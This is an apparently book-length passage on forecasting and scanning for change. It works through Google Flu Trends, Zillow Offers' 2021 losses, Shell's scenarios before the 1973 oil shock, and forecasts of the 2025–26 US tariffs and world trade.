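Lazer and his colleagues thought that Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause. The company reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. From June 2011 it suggested additional search terms, so somebody who typed "flu" might go on to search for treatments. From February 2012 it showed possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change would produce more searches about flu from the same number of sick people, but the model's estimates still depended, as Lazer puts it, on a constant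 relationship between the two.

The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. This is only a correlation, and outsiders couldn't test it by rerunning the model with and without the suspect search terms, because Google never published the 45 terms it used. The people who changed the search engine and the people who ran Flu Trends both worked for Google, so a monthly note from the search team to the Flu Trends team would have been an easy form of scanning.

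Google stopped publishing current estimates on 9 August 2015, but it left the old ones online and offered data to researchers. Later systems have mostly used search data to supplement official data. ARGO, a model from Harvard statisticians in 2015, combines search data with the CDC's past figures. It re-estimates its weights every week from the latest two years of data, so a search term whose meaning has changed soon loses influence. The CDC began running forecasting contests for outside teams in the 2013–14 flu season, and it now combines many of their models into one forecast.

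### Zillow Offers

Feeding the most recent error back into the forecast worked for Flu Trends because the same fault lasted for two years. The same approach worked less well in 2021 for Zillow, the American property website company.

Zillow was known for the Zestimate, its free estimate of what any home is worth. In 2018 it began buying homes itself in Phoenix and Las Vegas, through a business called Zillow Offers (Fortune, 2022). Owners who wanted a quick sale could sell to Zillow for a fee of 5 to 9 per cent, and Zillow then renovated and resold the homes. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that Zillow Offers could bring in as much as $20 billion a year within three to five years.

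Zillow Offers was meant to earn a small, steady margin for a service, not to bet on house prices. To do that, Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later, according to the shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. It publicly set a guardrail that the return on the homes it sold, before interest, should stay within 2 per cent of break-even in either direction.

This return is only a rough measure of forecast error, because the costs of renovation, holding and selling also affect it. It is too high if homes resell for more than Zillow expected and too low if they resell for less.

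| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Return on homes sold | Zillow's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Fewer than 1,903 | 1,975 | Above +2% | Decided to buy faster |
| April to June | 3,805 | 2,086 | +5.8% | Raised its offers and changed its pricing model |
| July to September | 9,680 | 3,032 | | Wrote down unsold homes by $304 million |
| October to December | Mostly homes it had already agreed to buy | 8,353 | −6.2% | Closed the business |

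RealTrends (2021) gives the first quarter's sales, and Michigan Public (2021) the third quarter's purchases and sales.

### Too low, then too high

In the spring, home prices rose faster than Zillow's models forecast, so the company bought homes cheaply without meaning to. Its competitors gained too. Homes that the four largest companies of this kind resold in the second quarter typically sold for 9.6 per cent more than they had cost, according to a Zillow research report that ChartExchange reproduces. The typical sale price in their main markets rose by 9.1 per cent over the same quarter, so nearly all of the gain came from rising market prices.

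Barton and the finance chief, Allen Parker, knew this. In August, on the *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), Parker called the benefit of the strong market temporary, and Barton said he expected returns to normalise as price growth "inevitably slows". About half of the improvement on a year earlier had come from lower purchase costs relative to resale prices. The other half had come from cheaper renovation, holding and selling, and Parker thought most of that would last.

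But Zillow also wanted to grow. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the home-buying division had lost $29 million in the second quarter despite its high returns, and Zillow believed that it could make money consistently only at a much larger scale. High returns also meant that sellers were getting less than they could have. So Zillow made stronger offers and tested how many more owners would accept them. It also launched a new pricing model, the Neural Zestimate, which put less weight on comparing successive sales of the same home. By the end of June it had agreed to buy homes worth $1.2 billion, more than double the value three months earlier.

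Then price growth slowed. On the November call at which Zillow (2021) explained the closure, Parker said that the forecasts had failed to keep up with the rise in prices in the first half of the year and that the rate of increase had then dropped sharply. House prices were still going up. To see how Zillow could lose money in a rising market, take an invented home worth $367,000 in July, with costs in the proportions that Parker gave for the second quarter:

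- The model expects prices to go on rising by 9 per cent a quarter and forecasts a resale price of $400,000 in October.
- Renovation, holding and selling will cost about $28,600. In the spring, Zillow would have paid $348,400 for such a home and kept $23,000.
- To bring the return back to zero, it now offers $371,400, which is more than the home is worth that day.
- Prices rise by 2.5 per cent, and the home sells for $376,000. Zillow loses $24,000, or 6.4 per cent of the sale price.

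The swing in the example, from +5.8 to −6.4 per cent, is close to Zillow's. In the example, half of the swing comes from giving up the margin and half from expecting too much of the market. Outsiders can't split Zillow's own loss in this way. When an analyst asked whether the forecasts or the market had caused the trouble, Parker answered that it was the forecasts, but a company testing how far it can raise its offers has also chosen to take some of the risk.

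Jeremy Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had for sale. In Austin, Texas, Zillow's asking prices were about 7 per cent below what it had paid.

### The alarm and the lead time

The guardrail gave a warning in the first half of the year, but Zillow responded badly. It took a return of +5.8 per cent as a sign that it was offering too little. The return was also a sign that the model could no longer follow the market, which was a reason to buy fewer homes until it could. Instead, Zillow bought two and a half times as many in the next quarter. Its *Reported Consolidated Results* show its stock of homes growing from $0.49 billion at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021.

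Changing the pricing model at the same time made the errors harder to interpret. The old model's errors are little guide to the new one's, so the running sums have to start again from zero. The first homes bought with the Neural Zestimate's help would have been reaching buyers just as the market slowed.

Slow renovation added to the delay. Zillow had overestimated how quickly it could expand, and builders were scarce, so homes sat unsold for longer than planned. With each extra month, Zillow had to forecast further ahead and wait longer for the sale that would show whether the forecast was right. On 18 October Zillow stopped agreeing to new purchases, but it already owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200, according to RISMedia (2021).

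Other signals appeared before the errors did. In *Where Zillow says home prices are headed in 2022*, Lambert (2021) noted on 11 October that more homes were coming on the market and that bidding wars had become much rarer. Zillow, which ran one of the country's busiest property websites, could have counted new listings and price cuts in each city every day. Yet its public forecast that day was that prices would rise another 11.7 per cent in twelve months.

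Zillow (2021) announced the closure on 2 November, along with the $304 million write-down and plans to cut a quarter of its staff. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it still had to buy. Barton said the company could probably fix its forecasts in most markets, but he couldn't accept the risk of making the same errors at ten or twenty times the size, which made Zillow look like "a leveraged housing trader".

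Zillow's correction was also too large. In February, Zillow (2022) reported that homes had resold for more than it had expected in November, and it wrote off only $93 million in the fourth quarter. Its estimates of resale prices had been too low, then too high, then too low again in less than a year.

### A rival in the same market

Zillow's competitors faced the same slowdown. When Zillow stopped buying homes in October, Redfin and Offerpad both said they would keep buying. Opendoor, the largest, bought about 15,000 homes in the third quarter, about 50 per cent more than Zillow. It reported a positive margin on the homes it sold both in that quarter and in the next, when Zillow lost 6.2 per cent. The slowdown alone therefore can't explain Zillow's losses. Opendoor had been buying homes for longer and had no other business, so it perhaps had more reason to get its offers right.

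Barton's worry about scale was still reasonable. Mortgage rates jumped in 2022, prices fell in many of Opendoor's cities, and the company lost $928 million in the third quarter. Economists had already been unsure where prices were heading. Just after Zillow closed Offers, Fortune (2021) compared forecasts of American house prices for 2022 that ranged from a fall of 2.5 per cent to a rise of 7.9 per cent, a gap of more than ten points in a business that could tolerate an error of two.

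### When to correct for the last error

Suppose a home buyer can choose between a forecast that never changes and one that adds the last error to the last forecast, and that price growth triples, stays there for another quarter and then falls back. The errors might look like this:

| Quarter | Actual price rise | Fixed forecast | Error | Corrected forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 0 | 3% | 0 |
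| 2 | 9% | 3% | +6 | 3% | +6 |
| 3 | 9% | 3% | +6 | 9% | 0 |
| 4 | 3% | 3% | 0 | 9% | −6 |

The corrected forecast is perfect in the third quarter, when the boom continues, and wrong in the fourth, when it ends. Both forecasts have the same average error, but their errors cost different amounts. A buyer whose forecast is too low makes low offers and loses the deal, while one whose forecast is too high gets the house but overpays.

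Correcting a model for its past errors helps if those errors usually last longer than they take to detect. Google could see its errors after two weeks, and they persisted for two years. Zillow had to wait three to six months to see an error, and by then the spring boom had faded. It could have corrected for only half the error, or corrected the forecast without raising its offers by the full amount, and accepted losing some sellers to Opendoor.

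### Average accuracy after a break

A company that judges its model by long-run average accuracy will notice a problem late. If a model missed by 1 per cent in each of thirty calm months and then by 6 per cent in each of the next three, its average error over the whole period would be about 1.5 per cent, within a limit of 2 per cent. The average over the latest three months would be 6 per cent. Short averages vary more, so it helps to track both. It also helps to compare the model with a simple alternative over the same period, as Lazer and his colleagues did when they compared Google Flu Trends with projections from older CDC figures.

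A model can be accurate on average for all the homes in a city and still overvalue the ones the company buys. Only about one in ten of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it. An owner who knows the basement is damp is more likely to accept a price that ignores the damp, so the homes Zillow bought probably included more than their share of those it had overvalued.

Averaging can also hide errors in opposite directions. Zillow's returns in the second and fourth quarters were +5.8 and −6.2 per cent, which average −0.2 per cent, well within the guardrail. But Zillow sold four times as many homes in the fourth quarter as in the second, so the average weighted by number of homes was about −3.8 per cent.

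## Shell's scenarios before the 1973 oil shock

Zillow needed three to six months to find out that a price forecast was wrong. An oil company that builds a refinery on a wrong forecast may wait five years for it to open and needs about fifteen to earn back the cost, so it learns of the error far too late for it to serve as a warning. Planners at Royal Dutch Shell, an Anglo-Dutch oil company, faced this problem in the late 1960s and began working out what would have to happen for their forecast to come true.

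From 1965 Shell planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered every step from the oil well to the petrol station for the next six years and forecast steady growth. According to Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), the managers who designed it had unconsciously assumed a world of "more of the same". Wack, an economist from Shell's French company, joined the London planning department in 1971. He and his colleague Ted Newland replaced the system with scenarios, accounts of several possible futures against which managers could test their plans. They took the idea from Herman Kahn, an American strategist who had written scenarios about nuclear war.

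In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped supplying some of Israel's allies. The price of oil quadrupled within months, and Shell became famous for anticipating the rise.

### What the planners watched

Governments of oil-producing countries earned most of their oil income from a charge on each barrel, known as the government take. The Tehran Agreement of 1971 set the take for the Gulf producers until a renegotiation in 1975. Most forecasters assumed that these governments would let the companies pump whatever customers wanted. Wack's team at Shell instead looked at what each government would gain by agreeing to this.

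| What they watched | What they found | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Producers' need for revenue | Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend | It would gain by leaving oil in the ground |
| Reserves | Iran's oil would last for fewer and fewer years in every scenario | Iran would stop trying to sell more and start charging more |
| The tax agreement | It came up for renegotiation in 1975 | Producers would demand much more by then |
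| Import dependence | American gas production stopped growing in 1972; Japan's oil demand was rising by about 20 per cent a year | Imports would soon grow much faster than the usual 2 million barrels a day each year |

The reserves row depends on the ratio of reserves to annual production. A country with 60 billion barrels in the ground that pumps 1.5 billion a year has enough for 40 years. If it doubles production and finds nothing new, it has enough for 20. A government that expects prices to rise then has a good reason to slow down.

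The planners also compared how much oil each country had with how much money it could spend at home. Indonesia had a large population and needed the income, but its reserves were limited. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had large reserves but did not need the extra income. Wack found no country with both the oil and the motive to produce the amounts in the forecast.

According to *The man who saw the future*, journalist Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, people throughout the oil industry knew that change in the Arab world threatened the old arrangements, but nobody was ready to act on it.

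### Predetermined elements and uncertainties

Wack sorted what he knew about the future into predetermined elements and uncertainties. Predetermined elements are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, people can predict without a forecasting model that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Wack thought managers had a right to know how uncertain everything else was.

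He came to regard an oil supply disruption and a steep price rise in the 1970s as predetermined, though the date, the size of the increase and the reactions of governments remained uncertain.

Shell's four scenarios of 1971 differed mainly in obvious ways, such as faster or slower economic growth, and top managers saw nothing in them to act on. In September 1972 the planners tried again with two families of scenarios. In the A family, a disruption came in 1975, and the planners explored how companies and governments might respond. In the B family, oil stayed plentiful. The planners included the B scenarios to show managers what would have to happen for their optimism to prove right.

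| How oil stays plentiful | What would have to happen | What the planners saw by 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Low growth | About ten years of weak economic growth | The strongest boom since the Korean War |
| Goodwill | Producers make concessions and consumer governments curb oil use at once | Governments that Shell spoke to seemed likely to act only after a crisis |
| "Three miracles" | Huge discoveries everywhere, producers happy to run down their reserves, and no wars or accidents | The Saudi oil minister saying that oil in the ground could be worth more than money in the bank |

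The last of these was the industry's usual forecast with its assumptions written out. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30 per cent chance of yielding the reserves needed to meet demand in 1985. If there were four such regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all four would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. For the forecast to hold, Saudi Arabia would also have to pump 24 million barrels a day, although the planners thought its government could not justify even 20 million at home. Because no spare capacity would remain, a single war or burst pipeline would cause a shortage.

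Managers who rejected the A scenarios as too gloomy therefore had to say which of the miracles they expected. An analyst can test almost any forecast of steady growth the same way. If the coat chain projects growth of 3 per cent a year for ten years, it expects to be selling 34 per cent more coats a year by the end. Unless the number of children rises, either each child must get more coats or rivals must lose customers, and the analyst can check whether either is happening.

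The method depends on planners judging correctly what is inevitable. Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on its scenarios. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he recalls that when Shell's planners updated their scenarios in January 1976, they still expected nuclear power to approach half of electricity generation by 1990. Nuclear power never came close to that share worldwide.

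### What Shell changed

Management responded to the 1972 scenarios by adopting scenario planning in the central offices and the larger national companies. A year later it recommended the method to the whole group and phased out the old planning system. The planners told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that their business was about to become a low-growth industry. Because the shock would affect each country differently, Shell also gave its national companies more freedom to make their own decisions.

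Some managers still doubted the timing, so the planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Managers could use them to work out how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

Wack admits that, in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Managers had found the scenarios interesting but carried on as before. He concluded that planners had to change how managers pictured the world, not just write good reports. The embargo soon convinced the remaining doubters.

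Shell also struggled to persuade governments. In October 1971 Sir David Barran, chairman of Shell's British parent company, warned the prime minister, Edward Heath, of a world energy crisis, but officials at the Treasury and the trade department expected oil prices to fall. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, reports that Shell's head of planning finally presented the crisis scenario in Whitehall in December 1973, when the real crisis was already under way, and that the exhausted head of the civil service slept through most of the presentation.

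One decision that did follow from the scenarios was bad. The planners had expected higher oil prices to favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, an American company with a new type of reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981.

### How much of the story is Shell's own

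Shell (2013) wrote in an anniversary book that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Wack, who led the scenario work, published the best-known account of it twelve years after the embargo. Jefferson and Turnbull give dates and figures from Shell's documents and British government archives that can be compared with these accounts.

| Date | What Shell's people put on record |
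|---|---|
| January 1971 | Oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975 |
| October 1971 | A world energy crisis between ten and twenty-five years away |
| January 1973 | A break in prices and supply before 1980, with oil at $6.15 in the highest scenario |
| May 1973 | A single "extreme" scenario that threatened the well-being of industrialised countries |

The embargo came in October 1973, and oil reached $13 by 1975, according to strategy+business. Shell's planners were right about the direction and the cause, but their tentative date was about two years too late and their price was less than half the actual one. Strategy+business says they warned of up to $10, which is more than Jefferson found in the scenario book. The higher figure may come from conversations, because Jefferson had privately told Barran to expect $10 to $12.

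The most famous image, of Shell as a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend, is also hard to date. Wack dates it to 1973, before the shock. Jefferson says the planners introduced it in the scenario book of October 1974, a year after the shock, and Turnbull reproduces a river diagram from that book. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, says the planners began work on the "Rapids" scenarios in 1971, so they may have developed the ideas before naming them.

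The historian Bretton Fosbrook is the most sceptical. In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), Fosbrook traces much of Wack's fame to business publishers in the 1990s, and to Kleiner in particular, who also ghostwrote books by two former Shell planners. Former Shell staff donated the main public archive on the scenarios. Fosbrook calls the link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable, and there are other explanations. For example, Shell and Esso had discovered the Brent oilfield in the North Sea in 1971, and its owners would have gained from the price rise whether or not they had planned for it.

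Turnbull accepts much of this criticism but finds in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company. Shell also did warn the British government before the shock, though BP gave a similar warning. Andersson adds that Shell feared governments would regulate or nationalise oil companies, and used its scenarios partly to persuade them not to.

Two former Shell planners argued in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the company's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. If so, a missed date or price matters less than whether the scenarios helped managers make better decisions. That standard is reasonable but harder to check, because nobody knows what Shell would have done without the scenarios.

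### Weak signals and graded responses

The oil shock also prompted a theory of how to act on incomplete warnings. Igor Ansoff, an American professor of management, published *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* in 1975. He pointed out that forecasts of Arab action had been publicly available, and some of the managers surprised by the crisis had them on their desks. He thought they had ignored the forecasts because ordinary planning requires enough detail to calculate profits, which early warnings lack. By the time the detail arrives, it may be too late to respond.

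Ansoff proposed matching the strength of the response to how much is known. He described five stages of knowledge, from a vague sense of threat to a known outcome. The table applies them to an invented ferry company that burned 500,000 barrels of fuel a year in the early 1970s.

| What the company knows | In the ferry company's case | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Something is coming | Oil executives say that cheap oil may not last | Awareness: work out how much of the business depends on fuel, and keep watching |
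| Where it will come from | Gulf governments, probably at the 1975 talks | Flexibility: lease the next ferry instead of buying it, and sign shorter contracts |
| What form it will take | The price may triple and deliveries may stop for weeks | Readiness: install bigger tanks and try out slower sailings |
| What to do about it | Sailing 20 per cent slower uses 36 per cent less fuel | Direct action: set a budget and prepare the slower timetable |
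| What the result will be | The company knows the price of fuel and the cost of going slower | Choose the most profitable option, as with any investment |

The early responses are cheap and easy to reverse, so the company loses little if the threat fades. They also save time later, because a company that has already tried slower sailings can change its timetable in a week.

The example also shows that a warning only has to be precise enough to lead to the right decision. Suppose the slower timetable saves 180,000 barrels of fuel a year but costs $1 million a year in lost trips. It pays for itself once fuel costs more than $5.56 a barrel. At $2 the company should keep its speed. At $6.15, the highest price in Shell's scenarios, slowing down is just worthwhile, and at $13 it saves a net $1.3 million a year. A manager who relied on the $6.15 scenario would have underestimated the $13 price by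 about half and still been right to slow down.

Ansoff's scheme also helps explain Shell's nuclear purchase. The planners knew where the threat would come from and roughly what form it would take, but they did not yet know which response would work. Buying half of a reactor company suited a later stage. Shell could have learned a good deal about the reactor's costs from a small research contract, for much less money.

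The scheme is less helpful for deciding which vague threats deserve even a cheap response. A company hears of hundreds, and paying somebody to watch each one soon becomes expensive. Companies also don't always learn about a threat in the order the scheme describes. In October 1973 most went from the first stage to the last in a few weeks.

### Using scenarios to direct scanning

Scenarios can shorten the list of outside changes to watch, because a description of how a future would come about also shows which events to look for. Shell's "three miracles" scenario required enormous oil discoveries in several regions, so staff could check each year's finds against it. The low-growth scenario required a long slump, and the boom of 1972 counted against it almost at once.

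Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, propose to make this a routine. They begin with the usual scenario workshop, in which participants define the problem, list what is predetermined and what is uncertain, and link the driving forces into plausible stories. The organisation then widens the range of stories to include good outcomes as well as bad ones. For each story, it works out which weak signals would already be visible if that future were coming, and scanners look for those signals.

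The coat chain might write one story in which parents rent children's coats by the month, and another in which a big rival stops selling children's clothes. For the first, its scanners would look for nurseries offering rental schemes and manufacturers advertising coats that survive fifty washes. For the second, they would look for smaller children's ranges in the rival's shops and leases it does not renew. The second, happier story is worth the effort because the chain would need to order more coats months before the rival's customers arrived.

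The proposal addresses a weakness of scanning without a question in mind. Rowe and colleagues write that scanners collect more information than anybody can interpret, and that they tend to be junior staff who don't know what worries senior managers. The Ericsson technician who was slow to pass on the news of the Albuquerque fire was in that position.

Scenarios can also narrow managers' attention to the futures they have written down, which they tend to base on recent events. Vecchiato found the opposite in a study of Shell in Russia, where scenarios about the growing role of gas and a more interventionist government helped managers notice and handle changes that none of the scenarios included. But Shell's planners had decades of practice, and a company that holds one workshop every five years is probably more at risk of tunnel vision.

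### Are signals visible only afterwards?

A more basic objection is that people recognise a signal only because they know what followed. Roberta Wohlstetter made this objection in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in December 1941. American codebreakers had intercepted a request from Tokyo for the exact positions of warships in Pearl Harbor. The message looked like an obvious warning after the attack, but beforehand officials knew that Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in many ports, and much of their other evidence pointed, correctly, to an attack in South-East Asia. Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had plenty of signals but could not distinguish them from the irrelevant and misleading material, which she called noise.

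Psychologists have since shown that knowing the outcome distorts judgement. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people the same short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. In a related study, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later recalled their predictions, many overstated the chances they had given to the events that had happened.

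Readers of Wack's account can easily make the same mistake. If they know about the embargo, they will notice the crisis scenario and pass over the other five in the 1972 set. British officials had reasonable grounds at the time to expect cheaper oil, since companies were finding new fields and extracting more from old ones.

The best reply is to write the signals down before anyone knows the outcome, then count how often they were right. Suppose a group of clothing chains buys from 50 factories. In January, its buyers record requests for early payment as a sign of trouble. By December, ten factories have failed to deliver.

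| | Failed to deliver | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for early payment | 7 | 8 |
| Did not ask | 3 | 32 |

Someone who investigates only the ten failures will find that seven of those factories had asked for early payment, and will wonder how the buyers missed it. The full table shows that eight healthy factories also asked. A factory that asks for early payment therefore has a 47 per cent chance of failure (7 ÷ 15), compared with about 9 per cent (3 ÷ 35) for the others. If moving an order costs £6,000 and a failed delivery costs £20,000, the buyers should move the order when the chance of failure is above 30 per cent. On these figures they should act on a request for early payment, although more than half of these requests will be false alarms.

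Indicators are harder to score when the events they predict are rare. Shell went through two oil shocks in the 1970s, far too few to show whether an indicator worked or was right by luck. It could have scored smaller steps, such as whether Saudi output and new discoveries each year kept up with the "three miracles" scenario. A written list of indicators also lets an organisation attach an action to each sign in advance, as the planners of London's flood defences later did. The list can't help with a future that nobody thought to describe, so somebody still has to read widely without one. Machines may be able to help with this, as Rowe and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms are better than people at finding faint but valid clues, and researchers have recently begun to test machines on weak signals.

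## Political conditions: the American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

Shell's planners watched governments whose interests changed over several years, but in 2025 forecasters had to follow an American government that could change its policy within a week. On 2 April President Donald Trump announced tariffs, taxes that importers pay at customs, on goods from almost every country, and on 9 April he suspended the highest rates for most of those countries. Higher rates on dozens of countries took effect on 7 August, although the European Union had negotiated a rate of 15 per cent on most of its goods, according to China Daily (2025). In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs, and Trump imposed others under a different law.

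Every forecast of world trade depends on an assumption about tariffs. Forecasters usually assume that governments will keep their current policies, because nobody can reliably predict the next announcement. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) explains in *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) that it makes this assumption even when a government calls a measure temporary. Such a forecast shows what would happen if policies didn't change, and it can go out of date the day after publication.

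### The forecasts and the results

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of international trade, forecasts the volume of goods that countries trade. Its April 2025 forecast, which the UN's *WTO / Global Trade Outlook 2025* (2025) summarises, assumed tariffs as they stood on 14 April. The WTO published its August forecast in *Frontloading, measured responses cushion tariff impact in 2025* (2025), its October forecast in *AI goods and frontloading lift world trade in 2025* (2025), and the result for 2025 in *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026).

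| Date | WTO: goods trade in 2025 | WTO: goods trade in 2026 | IMF: world economy in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tariffs | +2.7% | | +3.3% |
| April 2025 | −0.2% | +2.5% | +2.8% |
| July and August 2025 | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.0% |
| October 2025 | +2.4% | +0.5% | +3.2% |
| March and April 2026 | +4.6% (result) | +1.9% | +3.4% (estimate) |
| October 2026 | | +3.9% | +3.5% (estimate) |

The first forecast cuts were too deep. The WTO's April 2025 forecast was 4.8 percentage points too low, and the IMF's was 0.7 points too low. But the WTO's forecast from before the tariffs was also 1.9 points too low, so about two-fifths of its April error would have occurred even without a cut for tariffs.

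The IMF did better partly because tariffs affect trade far more than total output. It also presented its April cut as a range, from modest to significant, depending on how severe the tariffs turned out to be. The IMF (2025) said in October that the outcome was at the modest end. The WTO had also published an alternative, a fall of 1.5 per cent if the situation got worse, but none for a year in which trade boomed.

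The tariffs may have done harm even though the forecasts were too low. China's exports to the United States fell by about 20 per cent in 2025, or $105 billion, while its exports to other countries rose by $301 billion. American imports of goods other than AI equipment fell by 1.2 per cent that year, even though importers rushed to buy before the tariffs.

### Why the first cuts were too deep

The rush is clear in the quarterly growth of American imports. The WTO figures below give the percentage points that each group of goods added to year-on-year growth.

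| Quarter of 2025 | AI equipment | All other goods |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | +4.9 | +20.2 |
| April to June | +4.8 | −4.1 |
| July to September | +4.1 | −6.6 |
| October to December | +7.9 | −11.4 |

Importers had expected higher tariffs for months, so they brought goods in early. In August the WTO gave this as the main reason for raising its forecast of trade growth in 2025. But early shipping mostly moves trade from one quarter to another, so the WTO lowered its 2026 forecast at the same time and lowered it again in October. Its forecast of growth over the two years together barely changed, from 2.3 per cent in April to 2.9 per cent in October, so it had in effect moved the expected damage to 2026. Its latest figures put growth over the two years at about 8.7 per cent, so early shipping explains only the timing of the growth within 2025.

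The tariffs were also lighter than the announcements suggested. The government suspended many of them until August and exempted many goods, and few countries retaliated. The IMF's *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025) adds that sellers and importers absorbed some of the cost out of profits that had been healthy since the pandemic. The duty collected also rose more slowly than the announced rates, because importers had stockpiled goods or switched suppliers.

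The larger mistake was about trade in AI equipment, not tariffs. Trade in this equipment, which includes chips, servers and the machines that move data, rose by 21.9 per cent in 2025 to $4.18 trillion and supplied 42 per cent of the growth in the value of world goods trade. If its share of the growth in volume was similar, it added about 1.9 of the 4.6 points, and all other goods added 2.7. Those 2.7 points match the total growth forecast before the tariffs, although that forecast already included some growth in AI equipment.

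Forecasters who estimate trade from economic growth were poorly placed to predict this. About 36 per cent of ordinary investment spending goes on imports, compared with 70 to 90 per cent of spending on computer equipment and AI. So when companies spend $100 billion on servers instead of an average mix of investment, imports rise by perhaps $34 billion to $54 billion more than a model based on total investment would predict. World trade grew by 4.7 per cent in 2025, while the world economy grew by 2.9 per cent on the WTO's measure. The data-centre construction that raised PJM's forecasts of electricity demand had also changed the relationship between output and trade.

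The WTO's tariff adjustment made its October error worse. Economists started from a baseline of 4.1 per cent and subtracted 1.7 points for tariffs and uncertainty, which gave the forecast of 2.4 per cent. This adjustment was an overlay, like one the coat chain's analyst might add for a new rival. Without it, the error would have been +0.5 points instead of +2.2.

In March 2026 the WTO forecast that goods trade would grow by 1.9 per cent that year, with scenarios of 1.4 per cent if the war in the Middle East kept oil prices high and 2.4 per cent if AI spending stayed strong. By October it had raised its forecast to 3.9 per cent, well outside that range. IDC's phone forecasts had also fallen outside their earlier range. Trade in AI equipment rose by 67 per cent in the first half of the year and accounted for 47 per cent of all trade growth, according to Associated Press' *WTO raises merchandise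 trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026).

One of the WTO's indicators had suggested a stronger year. In January 2026, container traffic through the world's large ports was 6.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. But most of the increase was at Chinese ports, and traffic elsewhere rose by only 2.7 per cent, so the WTO had some reason to be cautious.

### What companies told investors

Many large American companies publish an annual profit forecast, called guidance. In April 2025 they had to decide what to do with the forecasts they had made in January.

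Delta Air Lines declined to confirm its forecast of more than $7.35 a share. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that growth had "largely stalled" amid uncertainty about global trade. In July Delta published a new forecast of $5.25 to $6.25.

United Airlines published two earnings forecasts, $11.50 to $13.50 a share if the economy stayed stable and $7 to $9 in a recession, and called the economy "impossible to predict this year with any degree of confidence". In July it replaced both with a single range of $9 to $11, between the earlier two. The two forecasts had shown investors how much United expected a recession to reduce its earnings, but the year matched neither scenario.

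General Motors told investors on 29 April to stop relying on its January forecast. Two days later it lowered its forecast for operating profit from $13.7–15.7 billion to $10–12.5 billion, and estimated that tariffs would cost it $4–5 billion. In October, after the government eased the tariffs on car parts, GM cut the estimated cost to $3.5–4.5 billion and raised its profit forecast to $12–13 billion.

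GM's method was the most useful to outside analysts because the company stated the cost of the tariffs separately. When the government changed a rate, an analyst could revise that one number and leave the rest of the forecast alone. Delta's three months of silence were honest but gave investors nothing to revise. Tariffs also had a more direct and measurable effect on a company that imports engines than on an airline, which worried that nervous passengers would stay at home.

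### After the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could not impose tariffs by declaring a national emergency, as Popli (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*. The administration then used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs for 150 days unless Congress extends them.

Forecasters disagreed about how much had changed. The WTO thought the American government had mostly swapped one legal basis for another. The IMF calculated that the average American tariff was 13.5 per cent at the end of March, down from the 18.7 per cent it had assumed in October. The IMF kept the Section 122 tariffs in its forecast for later years because it assumed the government would extend them or reimpose them under other laws.

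Forecasts of world growth for 2026 changed little. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) forecast 3.3 per cent in January, before the ruling and the war. The *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) put it at 3.0 per cent, and China Daily's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) reported a small increase in October.

After the ruling, the Court of International Trade ordered refunds for every importer that had paid the illegal tariffs. The government argued on appeal that Supreme Court precedent barred such a broad order, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. In November, with about $166 billion at stake, importers' lawyers asked for automatic refunds to everyone eligible, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*.

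Importers would be safer leaving possible refunds out of next year's budget and deciding now what to do with the money if it arrives. A company that paid $2 million and thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of a full refund might budget for $1.4 million, but like PJM's half-counted data centre, that figure is right only on average. If the company spends the money in advance and the appeal goes against it, it could be $1.4 million short.

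### Turning political risk into a number

The 70 per cent in that example is a judgement. Economists have also built indices of political risk that a computer can update every month by counting newspaper articles.

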